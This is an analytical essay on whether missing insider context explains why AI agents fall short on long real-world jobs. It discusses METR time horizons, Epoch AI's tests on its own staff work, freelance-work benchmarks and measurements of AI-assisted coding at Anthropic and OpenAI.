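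### A simple correction for context

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same issues. The simplest correction is to divide the horizon by that ratio. A job that takes a contractor 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 hours (27/18) and 5.4 hours (27/5).

The ratio also implies a delay. A factor of 5 is about 2.3 doublings, and a factor of 18 is about 4.2. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons measured in insiders' time would reach any given length roughly 8 to 15 months later than METR's figures do. The delay would have been 16 to 29 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling, so faster progress shortens it even if agents get no better at acquiring context.

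This calculation assumes that an agent's chance of success depends on how long the job would take an outsider. METR's experiment supports that assumption, but it covered only five issues and three old models. Human time does not predict success everywhere. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the model's success rate, even though price should be a reasonable guide to the hours of work involved. METR mentions this result and says the reason for it is unknown.

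A bigger problem is that the ratio comes from a few very short issues, while a contractor who spends 27 hours on a job learns the codebase along the way. If newcomers lose about 80 minutes however long the job is, which is also consistent with METR's times, the correction almost disappears. The table shows how much the answer depends on whether the loss is treated as a ratio or a fixed amount.

| Insider's assumed advantage | Insider's time for a 27-hour job | Delay |
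|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes on any job | 25.7 hours | about a week |
| 2 times as fast | 13.5 hours | 3.6 months |
| 5 times as fast | 5.4 hours | 8 months |
| 10 times as fast | 2.7 hours | 12 months |
| 18 times as fast | 1.5 hours | 15 months |

I think the first row is too optimistic, because longer jobs usually involve more of the codebase. The last two are probably too pessimistic for jobs of this length. Nobody has timed insiders and outsiders on the same three-day job, so we can't tell which of the remaining rows is closest to the truth.

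If the insider's advantage shrinks as jobs get longer, it also affects how quickly a model's time horizon grows on insider jobs. If onboarding adds a fixed 80 minutes, a model whose horizon rises from 85 to 100 minutes on METR's scale has improved by less than a fifth, but the jobs it can do have grown from 5 to 20 minutes of an insider's time. Progress on work that needs context would therefore look slow at first, then faster than METR's trend until onboarding time became small compared with the job.

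The delays also assume that every doubling takes the same time. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. But to match an insider's 27 hours at a fixed ratio of between 5 and 18, an agent would need a horizon of 135 to 486 hours on METR's scale, far beyond the tasks Nguyen and Fithian studied.

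### Newman's discount and the replies

Steve Newman, who wrote the LessWrong essay about METR's experiment, made a similar correction in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which he reduced to between 3 and 10 minutes for someone who knows the codebase. He also thought a 50% success rate was too low for a model to replace an engineer, and requiring 80% made the horizon about five times shorter. Combined with a tenfold reduction for context, this shortened the horizon 50-fold, or by 5.6 doublings. Making up that difference would take 40 months at seven months per doubling, or about 20 at the current rate.

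Newman expected further delays because real tasks are messier than METR's and many are outside software. He estimated that AI matching people across a broad range of tasks is at least ten years away. He acknowledged in a footnote that some of his reasons for expecting delays overlap. The contractors' slow times may already reflect some of the messiness of real work, so counting it again would exaggerate the delay.

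The main reply came from the commenter who expected the ratio to shrink on longer jobs. They suggested that a month-long job might take a newcomer two months, including the time to learn the context, or six in a particularly difficult field. That adds one to 2.6 doublings, or roughly 4 to 9 months at the current rate. Newman still thought that horizons of around an hour needed a substantial discount. The commenter accepted that missing context would make AI with horizons of 8 to 32 hours much less useful. Today's 27 hours is within that range, so the two disagree less about current agents than about later ones.

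Two readers also disagreed about what kind of worker a month-long horizon would represent. One compared it to what a smart intern might do in the first month. The other objected that interns can talk to colleagues and look for context, which METR's tasks don't require. On this view, the trend leads to a brilliant programmer who can do a month's work from a complete specification but can hardly get information from anyone. The objection is right about what the benchmark tests, although agents may acquire those skills anyway.

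METR's original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, so at the current rate the horizon would reach one month around September 2027. Adding the commenter's 4 to 9 months for context moves the date to early to mid-2028, and applying a fixed ratio between 5 and 18 instead moves it to mid to late 2028. All of these dates are earlier than the original forecast because the shorter doubling time has had a larger effect than the context discount.

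METR is wary of such extrapolations. Most jobs that take people months involve working with others, while all the tasks in its earlier suites are self-contained. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or with none. It had no tasks in which the agent works with a person over several exchanges, so it could not answer the question from its data.

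### Albanie's argument from context overhang

The researcher Samuel Albanie used the same experiment in 2025 to argue that METR's trend was too conservative. He predicted that horizons would first rise sharply above the trend and then grow more smoothly. His argument has five claims:

1. Onboarding makes people much faster at tasks that need context. Albanie took a factor of 10 from METR's experiment and attributed most of it to learning that the maintainers had already done.
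2. Models can take in information much faster than people, but companies do not yet give agents what they give their staff. Albanie called this gap the context overhang.
3. Once agents have this information, they will gain most of what people gain from onboarding, and perhaps more.
4. Many long, economically valuable tasks need a lot of context.
5. METR's trend comes from tasks that need little context, so it will be too conservative as the benchmark moves to longer tasks, provided that they remain representative of real work.

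The overhang includes chat threads, emails, future plans, records of earlier terminal sessions and the code of every library the project uses. According to Albanie, agents rarely receive this material because it is in formats made for people and sharing it creates security risks. He expected companies to overcome both obstacles because the information is valuable. An agent might then do better than any employee, since a model could know the 100 most relevant repositories and 100,000 chat threads and choose the best tool for each job. Albanie admitted that he kept using inferior programming tools to avoid learning new ones.

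Newman and Albanie disagree less than they may seem to. Newman argues that agents can currently do less of an insider's work than the horizon suggests, and Albanie argues that they could catch up quickly. Suppose that missing context now cuts horizons on such work to a tenth, and that agents gain all of that context over the next year. Gaining it would add 3.3 doublings, and METR's trend would add another 3.3. Horizons on this work would double about every 1.8 months during that year, and every 3.6 months afterwards. This would match the sharp rise and then smoother growth that Albanie predicted, though it depends on agents getting the full benefit of the context within a year.

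The third claim is the weakest because it treats access to information as nearly the same as knowing how to use it. In experiments, agents have often failed to use code they had already read, and memory of earlier tasks improved their results by at most a few percentage points. Those agents did not have a company's messages and plans, so the experiments do not test the claim directly.

The overhang also covers only what somebody has recorded. Albanie's list includes transcripts of in-person conversations, but most companies don't transcribe these. Google's remote hires started more slowly, which suggests that recorded information gives people only part of the benefit of onboarding.

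### Did the o3 results confirm his explanation?

A note on Albanie's forecast marks it as correct, citing METR's results for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR first estimated o3's horizon at about an hour and a half, well above the seven-month trend, and later raised the estimate to two hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier, had a horizon of about an hour on either task suite.

The forecast was right, but its success is almost no evidence for the explanation based on context. METR measured o3 on tasks that need little context, and it did not give the agent chat threads, emails or anything else from the overhang. The information that Albanie expected companies to supply therefore cannot explain o3's improvement on these tasks. The horizon can evidently rise above the old trend without any reduction in the overhang.

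*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about METR's January 2026 update, instead attributes the faster growth to increased spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the result, as it can in METR's suite. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November figures still show growth of about ten times a year, so no slowdown had appeared by then.

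To test Albanie's explanation properly, researchers would give the same model the same company tasks with and without the team's messages, plans and past reviews. If the explanation is right, tasks that insiders do much faster than outsiders should benefit much more from this information than self-contained tasks do. Horizons on work inside companies should also grow faster than the horizons METR measures as agents get access to more information.

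The company data available so far suggest the opposite. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on internal work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's results and, at OpenAI, have grown much more slowly. He uses figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The companies' tasks differ from METR's in more ways than how much context they need, so the gap does not refute Albanie either.

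### When a job is a bundle of tasks

Epoch AI raised a different objection in an essay about METR's original results. It asked why people still write their own emails if AI can do most tasks that take an hour. Part of the answer is that horizons vary widely between fields. The same method applied to chess would have given computers a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. METR, too, has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for mathematics.

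The essay's other explanation is that models lacked context. They could already write a good email in seconds, but answering a message about a possible position also required knowing whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. Following up on a project required knowing what the two people had said at their last meeting. Giving an agent access to a calendar is easy, but recording every conversation would be much harder because it raises security and privacy problems and people would have to accept being recorded. Epoch AI and Albanie both think agents lack information, but Epoch AI expects supplying it to take more work.

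The invoice export is a similar bundle of tasks. An agent may be able to add the column in a minute, but someone also has to ask finance which currency codes the company uses, decide whether the change might affect other customers, and approve the result. METR's horizon measures only work that an agent can finish alone from the instructions. An agent whose horizon doubles will write the code more reliably, but the change will still have to wait for an answer from finance.

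A ratio between insiders' and outsiders' times describes missing context poorly because it counts it only as additional time, which an agent with a long enough horizon could eventually make up for. If only one colleague knows a fact and the agent has no way to ask, it can't learn that fact however long it works. Once the agent can message that colleague, getting the answer may take a minute of work and a day of waiting.

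Breaking a job into smaller tasks does not remove the difficulty. If it did, Epoch AI notes, a machine that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. Someone still has to decide how to divide the work, pass each part the information it needs, and work out which part caused a failure, and doing this takes much of the context that the division was supposed to make unnecessary.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) tested for an effect of bundling across 18,796 tasks from 923 occupations. AI models judged whether an agent could do each task entirely by itself and estimated how long it would take a person. The probability of full delegation was highest for tasks of about 12 minutes. Very short tasks were often part of a physical or personal activity. Long tasks combined several steps, and one step that needed a person, such as signing off on the work, ruled out full delegation. Because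 the models supplied both the judgments and the times, the result reflects their assessments of work and does not measure what agents can do.

The 12-minute figure is not a time horizon, even if it is roughly right. A three-day job that needs one decision from a person may still be worth giving to an agent, as long as that person can make the decision without first spending hours learning what the agent has done.

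## How much long-running work do agents now do inside organisations?

At Anthropic and OpenAI, agents now help write code changes that would have taken a skilled engineer days by hand, while people who know the systems direct and review the work. Agents do less well when they have to finish a whole task alone. In November 2026, six models attempted regular work from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any task. The published results do not separate missing context from other causes of failure, so its effect has to be inferred from the agents' mistakes and how much help they had.

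### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his regular tasks to agents, and they failed all of them (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to five categories of work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

Epoch graded the results by hand against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could leave the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer versions of both. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The two newer models differed by 17 points on real work even though they are roughly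 level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

A score of 82% can still mean that most results are unusable. If a task had ten independent requirements and the model had an 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. To succeed half the time, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each one. Real requirements are not independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be earning their points on the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the October results if an employee had submitted them, though such drafts can still help someone who can correct them.

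The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because a test that drops each task once models can do it keeps only the tasks they still fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Did the models lack context or judgment?

Epoch's tasks require models to gather their own context. In the design task, the model also received many examples of Epoch's style. An experienced employee has more context, including years of colleagues' reactions to earlier work.

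The table sorts the failures Epoch described in the two rounds by whether a skilled newcomer with the same material would probably have made the same mistake.

| Failure | Information the model had | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a token budget too low for the models in its experiment, then reported the resulting failures as a key finding | Its own results, in which 22% of runs returned no answer | Judgment |
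| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart | Many examples of Epoch's charts | Mostly judgment |
| Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that staff could run | Uncertain, since a workable plan also depends on budget and staff | Either |
| Models relied on their first attempts | Enough to try again | Judgment |
| Models struggled to pick out the key findings | The results, but perhaps not what Epoch's readers already knew | Either |
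| Models preferred their own output to better human work | Both versions | Judgment |

The token budget is the clearest case. More than a fifth of the runs had produced no answer, and even a researcher who knew nothing about Epoch would suspect the set-up before drawing conclusions about the models.

The cluttered chart is harder to classify. Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one, but that designer knows what colleagues have liked and disliked, and some of this may be tacit knowledge that examples convey only slowly. A freelance designer who had seen only the same examples would be a better comparison. The freelancer would probably have noticed that Epoch's charts are uncluttered, so poor judgment seems a likelier explanation than missing tacit knowledge.

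The change between the two rounds supports the same conclusion. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, and extra context cannot explain that gain if the tasks and materials stayed the same. Easier tasks or more lenient grading are also unlikely explanations, because OpenAI's newer model scored the same as its predecessor.

In one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor. This is roughly the result to expect if they had the necessary skill and lacked only an insider's knowledge. But an employer may accept less thorough work from a contractor than from an employee, so the result is only weak evidence that context was what the models were missing.

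### Work that needs little insider knowledge

If missing context were the main obstacle, agents should do well on jobs designed for outsiders. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and a project counts as automated if the agent's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as quality that a paying client would accept.

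The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when an index of freelance projects began, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 16.1%, about twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. The rise came from better models, since freelance projects are meant to need little knowledge of the client's organization. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites a breakdown of failures on the index, in which 45.6% were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. Neither category suggests that agents usually failed because they lacked a fact about the client. However, many of the projects are visual, so the index is at best a rough guide to work on code.

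AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, requires agents to sort through thousands of messy files and balance people's conflicting demands. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall pass rate but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. These results count against the idea that agents will quickly match insiders once companies open up their records. They do not show that agents are worse at this than human newcomers, who would also struggle with thousands of unfamiliar files.

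### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the investigation took about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

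METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), summarised this as the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

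The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

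METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other changes alone would have made it about 1.2 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

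This is strong evidence that AI can contribute a lot to long-running work in a company whose staff know its systems well. It is much weaker evidence about how much context the agents themselves have. Anthropic's researchers can explain to an agent what they need, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and discard a bad result. The same doubling could occur whether agents had learned most of what the researchers know or the researchers still had to supply it for every task. The measured outcome also reflects any agent's work only indirectly, because it is the test performance of the models that the whole company produced.

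METR saw evidence that might have helped to distinguish these possibilities. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. If senior researchers were running out of time to write instructions or check results, that analysis would probably show it.

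Anthropic redacted much more than the material on bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but outsiders cannot check how it weighed the redacted evidence, much of which METR thought could be interpreted in more than one way.

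Anthropic's own statements need similar care. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

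### Contributions to OpenAI's Codex repository

Outsiders can check public code themselves. Epoch AI analyzed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into the public repository for its coding agent, Codex, between April 2025 and June 2026. The main results cover 41 core contributors with permission to change the repository directly.

Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each change without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then divided those hours among the days the contributor worked on the change. The table shows how often one person's changes on one day added up to at least 12 or 24 hours of work.

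| Quarter | Days of contributions | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, contributors had about 69 days on which they produced more than anyone could write by hand in 24 hours. The headline rise from 2% to 8% starts from a quarter with only two such days. The rise from about 1% in the second half of 2025 is better evidence because it is based on many more days.

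Epoch told the AI judges to base their time estimates on an engineer who already knew the codebase, and to leave out any time spent learning it. METR's time horizons mostly reflect people who are new to a project. So 24 hours here probably represents more work than 24 hours on METR's scale, because a newcomer would also need time for onboarding.

The judges, however, lacked an insider's knowledge. They saw only the description of each change and a sample of its code, so they might overestimate a job that looks laborious but is easy for someone who knows where everything is. Epoch repeated 20 of the estimates with the full change and tools for reading files, and the median estimate stayed the same. This rules out some errors, but a judge who can read the files still lacks the knowledge of someone who has worked with them for a year.

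Epoch treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs instead of writing the same code by hand. The judges' estimates also differed, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest on the median change. If all the estimates are twice as high as they should be, the 8.2% refers to days with at least 12 hours of work. The upward trend would remain if this error were constant, but not if it grew over time. Agents tend to write longer code than people, so the judges may increasingly be counting hours for code an engineer would not have needed.

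The analysis also can't show how often agents fail, because it covers only changes that OpenAI merged. It doesn't separate work that an agent did unattended from work that an engineer guided closely.

### Who writes the instructions and who reviews?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote much of that code, while the engineer directed and reviewed the work. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

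Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure also counts only code that passed review, so an engineer who discards two attempts for every one that is merged would appear just as productive as one who accepts the first.

The division of labor is more informative than the eightfold increase in code. At Anthropic, the engineers who know the system still set the direction and check the result. They cannot read eight times as much code with the same care in the same hours, so they must be spending less time on each line, spending more of the day on review, or relying on tests and other agents. Each of these would affect how much project context reaches the final change, since tests, for example, cover only what somebody knew to include.

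Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which wrote no code by hand, went further and let agents merge changes themselves. The agents' success in working unattended depended heavily on how the team had prepared the repository, which supplied much of the context in advance.

When companies ask employees how much AI helps them, the answers are a poor substitute for records of accepted and rejected work. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

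### Which work is practical now?

Agents can already take on long jobs if the goal is fixed, a measurement shows whether the result is good, and the files contain the necessary information. A typical example is making a program faster without changing its output. METR's pilot with two Claude models used a task of this kind, and participants didn't need to know a company's history. Moving a codebase to a new version of a library, reproducing a reported bug, and adding tests for existing behavior often meet the same conditions.

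Good documentation turns some insider work into work an outsider could do. The invoice change becomes suitable for an unattended agent once a test enforces the column order and the repository records which currency codes finance uses. Redesigning the export would be much harder to hand over, because someone has to decide which customers' systems may break and whether the benefits are worth the complaints.

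Long-running projects usually contain both kinds of work. An agent might spend two days converting a thousand files and then reach a case where the old code does something odd. An insider may know that a customer depends on that behaviour, or that it is a bug the team has been meaning to fix. The conversion is still worth delegating if the agent can ask, but if it guesses, somebody may have to check all thousand files for other guesses.

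### Other explanations for the gap

Agents may have all the context they need and still be too unreliable. If a job has ten stages and an agent completes each correctly 95% of the time, it will finish the whole job correctly about 60% of the time. Unlike failures caused by missing context, these failures often go away when the agent tries again with the same instructions. Companies can therefore make up for unreliability with automatic checks and repeated attempts, but an agent won't learn about the customer's accounting software by running the invoice job ten times.

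Random mistakes seem to be a smaller part of the problem than they were. Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and found that its remaining weaknesses were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). This is one user's impression, but it fits Epoch's results, in which models wrote up a faulty experiment as a finding or settled for their first attempt.

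Weak judgment is the best-supported alternative to missing context as an explanation for agents' failures, and benchmarks tend to hide it. *Benchmarking Real Work*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that benchmarks include too few tasks that are hard to grade and so may overstate how well agents do on long projects. It proposes that engineers save a copy of the repository and a rough specification before they start a job. After the job is done, an AI model expands the specification into a complete one with grading criteria. The engineer, who has just done the work, can check these criteria or grade an agent's attempt with much less effort than someone starting from scratch. The saved copies could also help to show why an agent failed. An agent that fails with the rough specification but succeeds with the complete one probably lacked information, while one that fails with both probably lacked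 ability.

A capable agent can also use better judgment to make up for some missing context, for example by putting a new column last to be safe. As models improve, missing facts may therefore cause fewer failures but a larger share of the remaining ones.

Permissions are a separate obstacle, because an agent may know exactly which record it needs but not be allowed to open it. METR's human investigators faced the same limit when they had 11 weeks and Anthropic's cooperation, but not unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models. Companies have good reasons to restrict agents too, since an agent that can read every customer contract can also leak one. To an outside observer, an agent that stops for lack of permission looks much like one that stops for lack of knowledge, but giving it a context file would not help.

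Even if agents had perfect information, a person would still have to be accountable for their changes. If the new invoice file makes a customer pay the wrong amount, the company needs someone who approved the change and can explain and defend it, which takes some knowledge of the system. A company that hands all its coding to agents may therefore still have to pay for people to learn the codebase, and they will have fewer chances to learn it by writing the code themselves.
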